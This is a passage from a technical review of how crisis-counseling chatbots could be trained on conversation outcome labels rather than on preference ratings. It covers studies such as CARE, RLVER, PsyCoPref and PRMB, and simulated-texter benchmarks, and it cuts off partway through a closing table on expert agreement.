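The study uses outcome labels to train the forecaster, identify the failed conversations and determine which counselors improved. But the reinforcement learning trains a model that describes counselors, and no model learns to write to texters. The reward depends on a counselor's average outcomes over two sets of 50 conversations, and these averages are much less noisy than the outcome of a single conversation.

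Nguyen and colleagues hope that services will eventually use their work to direct supervision to volunteers who are not improving through experience alone. They write that it does not use generative AI to replace human counselors. The reward does not measure whether a summary is accurate, so a supervisor would need to read the replies before giving a volunteer feedback based on the reward.

### From a changed forecast to a caused change

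A developer might still want to use a forecaster to credit replies when training a chatbot. Suppose the forecast of disengagement starts at 50% and then goes to 45%, 60%, 30% and 10% as the counselor sends four replies and the texter answers each one. If each reply is credited with the fall in the forecast that follows it, the credits are +5, −15, +30 and +20 points. These would add up to 40, the total fall in the forecast, even if none of the replies had affected the texter.

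The forecaster was trained on conversations in which human counselors chose their replies in response to the texter, so its forecasts are subject to the same confounding as those conversations. In their 2020 study of allocating counselors, Zhang and colleagues expected the effect of changing a counselor's behavior within a conversation to be harder to estimate than the effect of assigning a different counselor. Averaging a counselor's habits over many conversations removes much of the influence of any one texter, but a developer can't do this when crediting a single reply.

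Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, set out what such an estimate would require. They define the effect of sending message *a* instead of *a′* after the conversation history *H* as

E[*Y*(*H*, *a*) − *Y*(*H*, *a′*)]

where *Y*(*H*, *a*) is the outcome if the conversation reaches *H* and the next message is *a*. The history has to be the same on both sides. To estimate this from ordinary transcripts, researchers must assume that nothing missing from the recorded history influences both the choice of message and the outcome. Both messages must also have a real chance of following that history. And the same words must have a stable meaning, although "I understand your concern" can sound sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one.

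Fresh and Shin consider these conditions unlikely to hold in practice. Almost every conversation history is also unique, so usually no other conversation reached the same point and continued differently. A forecaster generalizes from other histories instead, but those come from different texters and counselors.

#### When a simulated reply becomes evidence

Scoring simulated replies adds another difficulty. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens it, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%.

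A forecaster can make the same mistake about counselors. Suppose half of counselors are skilled and half are unskilled, and the conversation so far doesn't show which kind is writing. Texters disengage from 20% of conversations with skilled counselors and 50% of conversations with unskilled ones. At this point in the conversation, 80% of skilled counselors and 20% of unskilled ones would write "That sounds really lonely," and the sentence itself has no effect.

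After reading that sentence, a perfectly trained forecaster would put the risk at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%. After any other reply, it would put the risk at 44%. The moment would look pivotal, and the sympathetic sentence would get credit for the lower risk. But if a developer inserted the sentence regardless of who was writing, the risk would stay at 35%.

The error shrinks if the earlier messages show how skilled the counselor is. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about any case where the observations reveal the hidden factor. Text counseling is fairly favorable here because the forecaster receives the same messages as the counselor, whereas a therapist in a room also sees the client's face. But a small forecaster will probably miss cues that a trained person notices.

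The forecast also assumes that the rest of the conversation will go as it usually does with human counselors. A policy could therefore get good forecasts for early replies that resemble a skilled counselor's, even if its later replies were bad. Training could also push the policy toward replies that the forecaster mistakenly rates highly.

#### Choosing where to randomize

Fresh and Shin address this by randomizing the next message at chosen points in a conversation. A crisis service could do the same by randomly offering counselors one of two drafts. The result would apply only to the kinds of moments the service chose to randomize.

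A forecaster could help choose the moments at which to randomize. If replies matter most at pivotal moments, a trial that randomized there would need fewer conversations, because larger effects are easier to detect. Detecting a rise in proper closings from 72% to 76% takes about 3,800 conversations, roughly a quarter as many as detecting a rise to 74%. If the forecaster picked the wrong moments, the trial would be less likely to detect a benefit, but the comparison between drafts would still be fair.

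The same trial would test the forecaster. Before each random choice, the service could record which draft the forecaster ranked higher. If texters disengaged at least as often when counselors were offered that draft as when they were offered the other, developers would have good reason not to use the forecaster to reward a chatbot's replies.

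## Training a model on outcome labels

The simplest way to train a model on outcome labels is to keep the conversations that ended well and train a language model to imitate the counselors in them. This requires no forecaster. More ambitious methods give extra weight to surprising successes, estimate the value of each reply, or have the model practice with simulated texters (language models that play the person in distress). Only simple imitation appears to have a published example built from real crisis conversations.

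### Imitating well-rated sessions

That example is CARE, which Astrin and colleagues built to suggest replies to counselors at Sahar, the Israeli chat service. Counselors still decide what to send. For each language, the researchers trained CARE on 800 sessions that the counselor had scored 4 or 5 out of 5, and kept another 200 for testing.

They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, separately for each language. One consumer graphics card was enough. If *x* is the conversation so far and *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the tokens in the counselor's reply, training minimizes

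*L* = −Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ₋₁*)

The model reads the texter's messages as part of *x*, but the sum covers only the counselor's words. The outcome label determines which sessions go into the training data but doesn't appear in the formula, so a session scored 4 counts as much as one scored 5.

To test CARE, the researchers had it write a reply at about 3,000 points in each language's test sessions and compared these replies with what the counselor wrote. Three untuned models, including the original Gemma, did the same task with the same instructions. The table gives the best untuned result on each measure.

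| Measure | CARE, Hebrew | Best untuned, Hebrew | CARE, Arabic | Best untuned, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in single words (ROUGE-1) | 0.235 | 0.150 | 0.327 | 0.075 |
| Overlap in word pairs (ROUGE-2) | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0.235 | 0.006 |
| Precision of matching phrases (BLEU) | 6.07 | 2.07 | 20.45 | 0.86 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 3.34 | 3.52 | 2.63 | 6.80 |

Perplexity here measures how unlikely a reply is under a small language model trained on Sahar counselors' messages, so a low value means the reply sounds like them. CARE also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words.

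Astrin and colleagues also checked whether CARE's replies were the same type as the counselor's: a reflection, a prompt to say more, a suggestion, or something neutral. The types matched 53% of the time in Hebrew and 74% in Arabic, significantly more often than with the untuned models. The classifier that identified the types was trained mostly on labels from the original Gemma. Gemma was fairly good at recognizing prompts but poor at recognizing suggestions, so the classifier may have the same weakness.

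CARE learned to write like a Sahar counselor. The untuned models had only a general instruction to be supportive, so they were bound to score worse on most of these measures. The measures also penalize a reply that is better than the counselor's if its wording differs.

Likeness scores may even favor stock phrases. In Arabic, CARE's overlap in word pairs was 72% as high as its overlap in single words, compared with 47% in Hebrew. Whole phrases must often have matched in Arabic, perhaps because Arabic-speaking counselors repeat more standard wording. Texters tend to respond less well to such wording, but a model that reproduces it will score well for likeness.

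One of CARE's published replies acknowledges how helpless a person feels about social anxiety and then asks, "Can you think of one thing that will make you happy now?" The acknowledgment is good, but the question seems abrupt, and a similarity score doesn't measure how the person would have taken it. Astrin and colleagues accept that similar text is no substitute for clinical effectiveness. As next steps, they propose ratings from practicing counselors and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would supplement the outcome label with human preferences.

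#### The missing comparison

Astrin and colleagues did not test a model trained on unfiltered sessions. Their results show the benefit of training on Sahar's conversations, but not whether choosing the highly rated ones helped. To find out, they could train a second copy of Gemma on 800 sessions chosen at random and a third on 800 low-scoring ones. Counselors or clinicians could then compare the three models' replies without knowing which model wrote each one.

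The difference might be small. At least 42% of the Arabic sessions had a score of 4 or 5, so a random sample of 800 would include about 340 such sessions. Counselors at one service also follow the same training whether or not a session goes well, so much of what CARE learned is probably in the poorly rated sessions too.

### Giving surprising successes more weight

Selecting good endings also selects easy cases. A developer can reduce this problem by training on all conversations and weighting each reply by how much better the conversation ended than expected:

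*L* = −Σ *wᵢ* log π(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*), with *wᵢ* = exp[(*Yᵢ* − *V*(*xᵢ*)) / β]

Here *Yᵢ* is 1 if the conversation ended well and 0 if it didn't. *V*(*xᵢ*) is the expected outcome just before the reply, which a forecaster could estimate. A smaller β makes the weights more uneven. With β = 0.5, the weights are:

| Expected chance of a good ending | Weight if it ends well | Weight if it ends badly |
|---|---|---|
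| 0.9 | 1.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 3.32 | 0.45 |

A good ending in an easy case is weak evidence of a counselor's skill, because almost anyone would have achieved it. A good ending in a hard case counts nearly three times as much. Jo and Kim from the earlier example are equally skilled, but Jo took mostly easy cases, so she handled 62% of the conversations that ended well. These weights would reduce her share to 45%, which is slightly too low but closer to the fair share of 50%.

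The weights also change within a conversation. If the expected outcome was 0.4 when a counselor sent a difficult reply and 0.9 by the time she said goodbye, the difficult reply gets a weight of 3.32 and the goodbye gets 1.22. A model that imitates good sessions without weights learns as much from the goodbye as from the difficult reply.

However, *V* can adjust only for difficulty that shows in the text, so the weights will penalize a counselor whose texter hides how much danger they are in.

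Weighting by single outcomes also improves a model slowly. Suppose counselors use two replies equally often at the same point, and 60% of conversations end well after the first and 50% after the second. With β = 0.5, a model trained on the weighted data would choose the better reply 53.5% of the time. Lowering β can't raise this above 54.5%, the same result as discarding every conversation that ended badly, because half of the conversations with the worse reply still end well and the model learns to copy it from those.

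If the developer instead knew the two success rates and used them in place of *Yᵢ*, β = 0.1 would make the model choose the better reply 73% of the time. So it would be worth estimating each reply's success rate, although the estimate could be wrong. Nobody appears to have published an outcome-weighted model of crisis counseling, though a service with labeled conversations could train one for little more than the cost of ordinary fine-tuning.

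### Learning from logged conversations alone

The most cautious way to use such estimates is to leave the language model unchanged. In *CHAI* (2022), a system for bargaining over items on Craigslist, a language model proposed several replies and a second model, trained on the outcomes of past negotiations, chose among them. Similarly, a crisis service could have the language model draft ten replies and show the counselor the one for which a forecaster predicts the lowest risk of disengagement. The forecaster could only choose among replies that the language model was already likely to produce.

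A developer could go further and use the forecaster as a reward model. The policy would write replies to the histories of real conversations, and training would make replies with better predicted outcomes more likely. This would not require texters to take part, but because none would respond to the replies, the policy would learn entirely from the forecaster's predictions, including confounded ones.

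Offline reinforcement learning uses logged conversations more fully. The developer splits each one into steps. A step consists of the conversation so far, *x*, the counselor's reply, *y*, and the conversation after the texter's answer, *x′*. Training then estimates

*Q*(*x*, *y*) ≈ *V*(*x′*), where *V*(*x*) is the highest *Q*(*x*, *y*) of any reply

*Q*(*x*, *y*) is the chance of a good ending if the counselor sends *y* and continues as well as possible. At the last reply there is no *x′*, so training fits *Q* to the outcome label. Repeating the calculation carries information about the outcome back toward the start of the conversation.

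Offline reinforcement learning can combine the good parts of different conversations. Suppose one counselor opens well but ends clumsily, and the texter leaves. Another opens clumsily but recovers, and the texter ends up calmer. A model trained to imitate only successful conversations would learn the second counselor's clumsy opening. Offline reinforcement learning can give credit to the first counselor's opening, because it led to a point from which other counselors have succeeded.

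#### Replies no counselor ever wrote

The trouble comes from taking the highest *Q* over all possible replies. Counselors never wrote most of them, so the logs contain no outcomes to correct mistaken estimates. Suppose that ten replies all have a true value of 0.50 and that the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will average about 0.65. Training then uses 0.65 as the value of that point in the conversation, which carries the error into the estimates for earlier replies. A policy trained this way would favor the replies whose values are most overestimated.

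*Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) addressed this in ordinary chat. The researchers put chatbots online, collected users' feedback, and trained new models on the conversation logs. Their method penalized replies that a standard language model would find unlikely, and it used low estimates of a reply's value when it had little evidence. In ratings by 80 users, it did significantly better than earlier offline methods.

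Because of the same caution, a model can learn to choose better among the replies counselors already give, but it will rarely find a better reply that none of them has tried. This limit is probably acceptable for crisis counseling.

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest application to counseling. One of its two datasets contains 1,053 emotional support conversations in which the person seeking help rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation. These ratings are outcome labels from the right person, but the conversations are about everyday problems rather than crises.

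Hong and colleagues tried to fill in the missing replies. A language model read each finished conversation and suggested what the supporter could have written instead, since mistakes are easier to spot afterwards. A second model, fine-tuned on the real conversations, wrote how the rest might have gone. A third guessed the outcome from examples with real ratings. The researchers expanded the data to five times its original size this way and then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with offline reinforcement learning. The final policy has the form

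π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp[(*Q*(*x*, *y*) − *V*(*x*)) / β]

where π₀ is a model fine-tuned to imitate the conversations. The exponential is the same weight as before, with an estimated average in place of a single outcome. In practice the method makes this choice one token at a time.

Hong and colleagues' main results come from the other dataset, in which the model tries to persuade people to give up to $2 to charity. With simulated users, the model's average reward was 0.85, compared with 0.40 for a carefully prompted GPT-3.5. With 15 real people, the averages were 0.57 and 0.51. That difference could easily be chance, because there were at most 45 conversations per model and the donations varied widely. Hong and colleagues say the gain was larger in simulation because half of the simulated users were unfriendly or skeptical, while fewer of the real people were.

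A model that imitated only the most successful quarter of conversations did worst with real people, at 0.31. The researchers suggest that models trained only on successes become too optimistic and, after a refusal, either get pushy or carry on with the same approach. CARE also learned only from sessions the counselor considered successful, so it may have seen too few examples of how to respond when someone rejects help.

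The invented continuations also weaken the case for outcome labels, because a language model wrote the person's answers and gave the rating in four-fifths of the expanded data.

### Practicing on simulated texters

A simulated texter can answer any reply, including one no counselor has written. The developer can also return the simulation to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different reply. This is impossible with real texters, which is why it is hard to trace a conversation's outcome to one reply.

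Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used simulated people both as conversation partners and as the source of the reward. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3, played someone with a particular personality, background, goal and hidden intention. After each reply it reasoned about how the person would feel, updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and wrote an answer based on that feeling. A conversation ended after ten turns at most, or earlier if the score fell to zero or the person got what they wanted. The reward was

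*r* = *e_T* / 100

where *e_T* is the final emotion score. The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024 with no special training in emotional support. It practiced on 500 scenarios covering topics such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. In the best version, the model had to write down its reasoning before each reply.

| Model | Score in supportive conversations | Score in everyday chat |
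|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| The same model after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not trained this way | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The share of supportive conversations that ended with a very low score fell from 76% to 9%. The small model's mathematics and coding scores barely changed. During training, it began using much more praise and empathy. It still rarely gave advice, but its advice was better received.

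But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of simulated person. It remained far behind Gemini in everyday chat, which it had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from explicit reasoning. That makes the score easier to inspect, but nobody can verify that a real person would have felt the same way. The researchers point out that the score correlates with an established questionnaire about relationships. But the score is still a language model's estimate of how someone would feel, so it resembles a preference rating more than an outcome label.

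Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated person, who expressed less and accepted 33.1% of the model's approaches instead of 52.4%. When they tested the original trained model on this person, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. Training on the stricter person led to an even lower score of 44.7 on the same test. They suggest that a very reserved person gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from. This matters in practice because texters in crisis can be very reserved.

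#### Rewarding what a person needs at the time

A single emotion score can't show whether someone needs comfort or help thinking through a problem. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores, one for the simulated person's emotion and one for how well that person understands and plans for their situation.

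How much each score counts depends on how agitated the person is. The assumption is that people are most open to guidance at a moderate level of agitation, and that this level differs between people. If *x* is the current agitation from 0 to 1, *a* is the level at which the person is most receptive, and *d* is how quickly receptiveness falls away from it, the weight on thinking works out as

*w* = (*x*/*a*)^(*ad*) · ((1 − *x*)/(1 − *a*))^((1 − *a*)*d*)

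and the weight on emotion is 1 − *w*. For someone with *a* = 0.4 and *d* = 5, an agitation of 0.8 gives a weight of about 0.15 on thinking and 0.85 on emotion. When agitation falls to 0.5, the weight on thinking rises to 0.90. The simulated person is therefore ready for suggestions only after calming down, which agrees with the findings about suggestions that come too soon. But here the agreement comes from an assumption that the researchers built in.

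At each point in a conversation, the model writes four replies. The simulator continues from each one, and the reward is based on the change in both scores over the next two turns. The method combines the two changes using the weights above if the scores move in the same direction, and equal weights if they move in opposite directions. For example, if a reply raises the emotion score by 4 and lowers the thinking score by 6, the weights of 0.85 and 0.15 would give a reward of +2.5 despite the harm to the thinking score, while equal weights give −1.

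Training then favors replies that do better than the average of the four:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the four rewards) / (their standard deviation)

All four replies go to the same simulated person at the same moment, so differences between cases cannot favor one reply. This is also true of preference ratings, but this comparison includes what happens after each reply. Looking ahead two turns worked better than looking ahead one, which misses delayed effects, or three, which mixes in the effects of later replies.

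Before this stage, Bo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on selected replies, which another language model had rewritten with access to the simulated person's hidden needs. The table shows the average of the two scores separately for simulated people like those in training and for others with different patterns of receptiveness.

| Model | People like those in training | Different people |
|---|---|---|
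| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 58.91 | 51.62 |
| RLVER | 66.88 | 69.85 |
| Fine-tuning only | 73.48 | 71.63 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.09 | 73.35 |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 5.6 points for familiar simulated people but only 1.7 for the different ones. Several larger general models also scored slightly above 79.09 without any of this training, so a developer with access to a strong current model might see much smaller gains from the method than those reported here.

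The results also depend on which language model plays the person. RLVER was 8.0 points ahead of the untrained model when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the person, and 2.1 points ahead when a small OpenAI model did.

Bo and colleagues also tested their model outside their own simulator. Four college students generally preferred its conversations to RLVER's, and it did well with two simulators that other researchers had built. To test transfer "to the real world", they had the model write replies within existing counseling dialogues, so no live person responded to it. They say that simulated feedback only approximates real reactions and that the method is no substitute for professional counseling.

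#### A test with people playing patients

Psychiatric intake provides better evidence that training in simulation can carry over to conversations with people. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to take a patient's history, consider diagnoses and plan initial treatment. In simulation, the model's score on a clinical checklist rose from 0.379 to 0.706.

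They then had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 pairs of matched cases, once with the trained model and once with the original. The psychiatrists did not know which model they were talking to. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts, and the trained model did better in 76.7% of the pairs.

The gain evidently did not depend on having a language model play the patient. But the psychiatrists who played patients were following standard cases, and a good intake interview depends largely on asking the right questions. Whether a frightened person calms down depends more on how they take each reply, which a psychiatrist playing a role may not show accurately. The researchers want the remaining safety problems fixed before anyone tests the model with real patients.

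### How closely simulated texters resemble real ones

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depression patients to people in conversations about depression. It tested seven language models in two simulation systems. The people averaged 18 words per message, while the simulated patients averaged between 64 and 319, depending on the setup.

The simulated patients also improved too fast. Most had stopped simply describing their problem by about the third turn, and many had become positive by the fourth. More than 40% of the real people were still describing their problem at each of the first 16 turns. Between 30% and 50% of the real people's messages at a given turn were emotionally neutral, but the simulated patients wrote almost no neutral messages after the first turn.

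Larger models did not reliably simulate more realistic patients. A setup with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored best overall, and one 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model beat its 120-billion-parameter version. Hoang and colleagues suspect that stronger models write patients who are too coherent and self-aware. When 20 mental health professionals chose the more realistic of two simulated conversations, their majority choice agreed with the ranking about 92% of the time. However, the test used only pairs that were far apart in the ranking.

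*Empath* found nearly the opposite problem in synthetic crisis conversations about grief. It compared conversations written by three leading language models with real ones from Crisis Text Line. Synthetic texters followed a negative message with another negative one 89.4% of the time, compared with 84.1% for real texters. They also moved directly from a negative to a positive emotion less often, at 10.3% versus 14.9%.

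The two studies used different problems, instructions and measures, so both results may be right. The people in the depression study were also acting or taking part in crowdsourced conversations, while *Empath* had real texters. A developer can't fix simulated texters just by telling them to recover more slowly, because in some setups they already recover too slowly.

Both studies found too little variety in the model-written conversations. *Empath* sorted the real conversations into five patterns, such as early recovery and distress that never resolves, and each pattern accounted for 19 to 22% of them. When a single model wrote the whole conversation, 34% followed one pattern of steady improvement. When a separate model played each role, 64% ended in unresolved high distress, partly because of the rule for stopping the conversation.

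Training works better when the simulated people vary. When Bo and colleagues gave them all the same pattern of receptiveness, fine-tuning raised the model's score from 58.91 to only 60.55, compared with 73.48 when the patterns varied. A policy trained on similar texters could learn one routine that suits them all and fail with a real texter who needs something else.

Simulated texters could also write realistically but react wrongly. In Louie and colleagues' trial of counselor practice, the simulated patients responded in much the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so a policy could not learn empathy from them. For training, the most important requirement is that a simulated texter respond better to the same replies that a real texter does.

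A crisis service could check this with a trial that randomly offered counselors one of two drafts. The developer would give both drafts to a simulated texter at the same point in the conversation, repeat this for many conversations, and see whether the kind of draft that had worked better with real texters also worked better in simulation. A simulator that failed this test would be a poor source of reward even if clinicians found it convincing.

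### Whether people respond to a machine in the same way

The outcome labels from crisis services describe conversations with human counselors. A model could learn to write exactly what a good counselor would write and still get a different result, because "I'm here with you" may mean less to a texter who knows that a machine wrote it. Some people may also find it easier to tell a machine something shameful. The logs contain no evidence about either effect.

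Some people form a bond with a chatbot. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. On a standard questionnaire, users rated whether they and Ash understood each other and worked toward shared goals. Their ratings were comparable to those in traditional care, and higher ratings predicted better results. Average depression scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations over six weeks.

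The study had no comparison group, so some of these people would probably have improved anyway. The researchers, some of whom work for Slingshot AI, reviewed 1,808 user records but included only people who had completed at least one follow-up, which left out users who disliked Ash and quit immediately. They also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts that needed urgent attention. The study shows that some people who choose a chatbot can feel understood by it, but a texter who contacts a crisis line expecting a person may react differently.

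Suggesting drafts to counselors, as CARE does, avoids much of this uncertainty. The texter still talks to a person, so the conditions are closer to those in which the service collected its labels. The service could also label the new conversations the same way and see whether outcomes improved.

### Models trained on real people's outcomes

No published model appears to have been trained by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real crisis texters. CARE uses real crisis conversations, but the counselor supplies the label, which is used only to select the training data. Hong and colleagues started from ratings by people who were seeking help but were not in crisis.

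Ash may be the commercial product that comes closest to training on outcomes. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* describes three stages: training on a large collection of behavioral health data, fine-tuning by the company's clinical team, and reinforcement learning from both immediate and longer-term "signals from the conversation". Tech Brew (2025) describes the last stage as reinforcement learning from human feedback, based on users' interactions with Ash. Hull and colleagues mention the training data and the clinicians' annotations but no training on outcomes.

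Slingshot AI does not specify the signals. They could include changes in users' symptoms, which would be outcome labels, or users' ratings of individual replies, which would be closer to preference ratings. They could also include how often people return, which would be worrying in a mental health product because some people keep returning to a service that isn't helping them.

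## Outcome labels compared with preference ratings

Outcome labels would compete with preference ratings, which developers already use. In recent counseling research, language models produce most of these ratings, and clinicians check only a sample. The choice is therefore often between a real texter's judgment and a language model's prediction of a clinician's judgment.

### How developers make preference ratings now

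In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built PsyCoPref, a public set of more than 36,000 pairs of replies. They started with 26,483 messages in which people describe a problem. For each message, four language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles.

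Four of the principles are basic requirements: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The others, which come from counseling theory, are that a reply should help clients explore their own thoughts, support their control over decisions, and suit their readiness to change. A pair of replies entered the dataset only if their average scores differed by at least one point. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the close calls, where a developer most needs guidance.

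Two psychotherapists judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87%, and their choices matched GPT-4o's labels on 92% and 85%. A reward model trained on the pairs matched GPT-4o's labels more often than either therapist, on 98.1% of the test pairs, partly because the test pairs set the best of several replies against the worst. But the model has also learned to predict GPT-4o's labels, probably including some where a therapist would have chosen the other reply.

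The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization. This method trains the policy on pairs of replies without reinforcement learning. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, it minimizes

*L* = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) and π₀ is the model before this training. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the most successful version, the policy wrote eight new replies to each message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and training continued on those.

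With GPT-4o as the judge, the original Llama's replies beat GPT-4o's own 29.3% of the time, and the trained model's did so 87.0% of the time. When the replies had to be of similar length, the rates were 18.5% and 77.0%. GPT-4o also supplied the training labels, so the trained model's higher rates partly reflect training on GPT-4o's own judgments. However, the therapists also preferred the trained model, and GPT-4o's choices matched the experts' in 82.5% of 200 pairs, so the improvement seems real, at least in the therapists' judgment. Each example consists of one message and one reply, and no client responded to any of these replies.

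In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to include the client's view. They had GPT-5 score pairs of replies from the perspectives of the client, a counselor and an outside judge, using seven measures in total. They kept a pair only if the preferred reply was no worse on any measure and better on at least three, which left 3,667 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs guided the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter policy that could look up good replies to similar situations. Human judges preferred the policy's replies to those of GPT-4o with the same kind of look-up in 57 of 100 conversations.

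The strict filter discards every pair in which one reply is better for the client and the other is better counseling. A texter's outcome label and an expert's rating would be most likely to conflict on those pairs, so the reward model never learns how to handle them. Also, the client's score is GPT-5's estimate of how a person would feel.

### Reward models in longer conversations

A reward model that does well on single replies may miss problems that build up over time. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 reward models on 118 six-session courses of cognitive behavioral therapy, some from textbooks and professional sources and others synthetic. The reward models read a summary of the therapy so far and the latest messages. They then had to prefer the counselor's original reply to replies that language models had written with subtle faults. These faults were based on 21 kinds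 of bad experience that therapy clients have reported.

The model with the best overall score chose the counselor's reply 86.5% of the time when there was one alternative, but only 67.0% of the time when there were four. Zhou and colleagues conclude that tests on pairs may overestimate reward models. Some decline is inevitable, because the model has to rank the reply above four alternatives instead of one. If those four comparisons were independent, it would get them all right only 56% of the time. Still, a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of many drafts should expect many more mistakes than its accuracy on pairs suggests.

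Six of the stronger models averaged 85.8% on pairs where the therapist misbehaved, for instance by judging the client, but 79.4% on harms from the treatment itself, such as the client losing hope or developing worse problems. Outcome labels should be useful here because these harms eventually show in the client's state. PRMB can't test this because its correct answer is always the counselor's original reply, whether or not that reply helped.

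#### Rubrics that change during a conversation

A rubric, or written scoring guide, usually stays the same throughout a conversation, although what a person needs does not. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write a new rubric at every turn. They call the method CARE, but it has no connection with Sahar's CARE. Each rubric has criteria for understanding the person's situation, validating their feelings and strengthening their ability to act. The reward is

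*r* = Σ_d *w_d* · (average score on the criteria for *d*)

where *d* stands for one of these three aims and the weights *w_d* add up to 1. Suppose a reply scores 0.5 for understanding, 0.9 for validation and 0.2 for strengthening the person's ability to act. With weights of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, its reward is 0.70. Later, when the person wants to know what to do, the weights might be 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60, and the same reply would earn only 0.38.

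The rubric writer learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. After training, it gave validation the most weight early in conversations, but from around the eighth turn it gave understanding more weight than validation. This fits the evidence that suggestions can come too soon. The shift was not written into the formula, unlike the one in Bo and colleagues' need-aware rewards.

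With simulated people, RLVER's average score rose from 46.5 to 91.4 when the new rubrics replaced its original reward. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose the new model's replies 51.5% of the time, compared with about 24% each for RLVER and MICA. But on 166 new pairs, the rubrics scored the reply people had preferred higher in only 59.4% of cases, and the other reply higher in 29.1%. The high scores with simulated people therefore overstate how well the rubrics capture human preferences.

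#### What "outcome reward" usually means

Papers on emotional support sometimes use "outcome reward" to mean a score for the model's final reply, regardless of how the person fared. The term comes from training models to reason, where an outcome reward scores the final answer and a process reward scores the steps that led to it. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way. Its model analyzes the conversation, infers the person's emotion and chooses a strategy before it replies. The model receives half a point for each step that a reward model judges correct, half a point if the final reply is at least as good as a reference reply, and one point for following the format.

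The "outcome" is thus a preference rating of one reply, worth at most half a point out of three, so PEER is not evidence about outcome labels. The rating also appears to be the hardest part to judge. When annotators compared replies, the reward model predicted which of four possible answers they chose with 62% accuracy.

### How far experts agree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score eight qualities from 1 to 5. They did not know which model had written each reply.

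The three psychiatrists agreed poorly in their ratings. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, was 0.269 overall and ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. Averaging all three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the overall figure to about 0.53. By the same calculation, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability.

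Disagreement was greatest on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and smallest on replies about ADHD. Interviews helped explain why the psychiatrists disagreed. One first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, another gave more weight to whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. One psychiatrist also said that there is no objective test for a good response. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

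The figures probably overstate the problem for preference ratings. This type of intraclass correlation treats consistent differences in strictness between raters as disagreement, but a judge who compares two replies is equally strict with both. For example, one psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 for stating the limits of AI, mainly because so few explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI. In a comparison, that strictness would mostly produce ties. However, the psychiatrists would still differ in what they valued, and three raters are too few to show how common such differences are.

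Clinicians agree much more when they rate specific behaviors. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety rubric from the mental health company Spring Health. Six of the company's clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot had named a crisis service. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which clinicians with little training on the rubric gave the same rating only 36 to 48% of the time.

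The table puts the studies on roughly the same scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, PRMB | A counselor's reply or a flawed one | about 0.79 |
| Bentley and colleagues, VERA-MH | Specific safe and unsafe behaviors | 0.77 |
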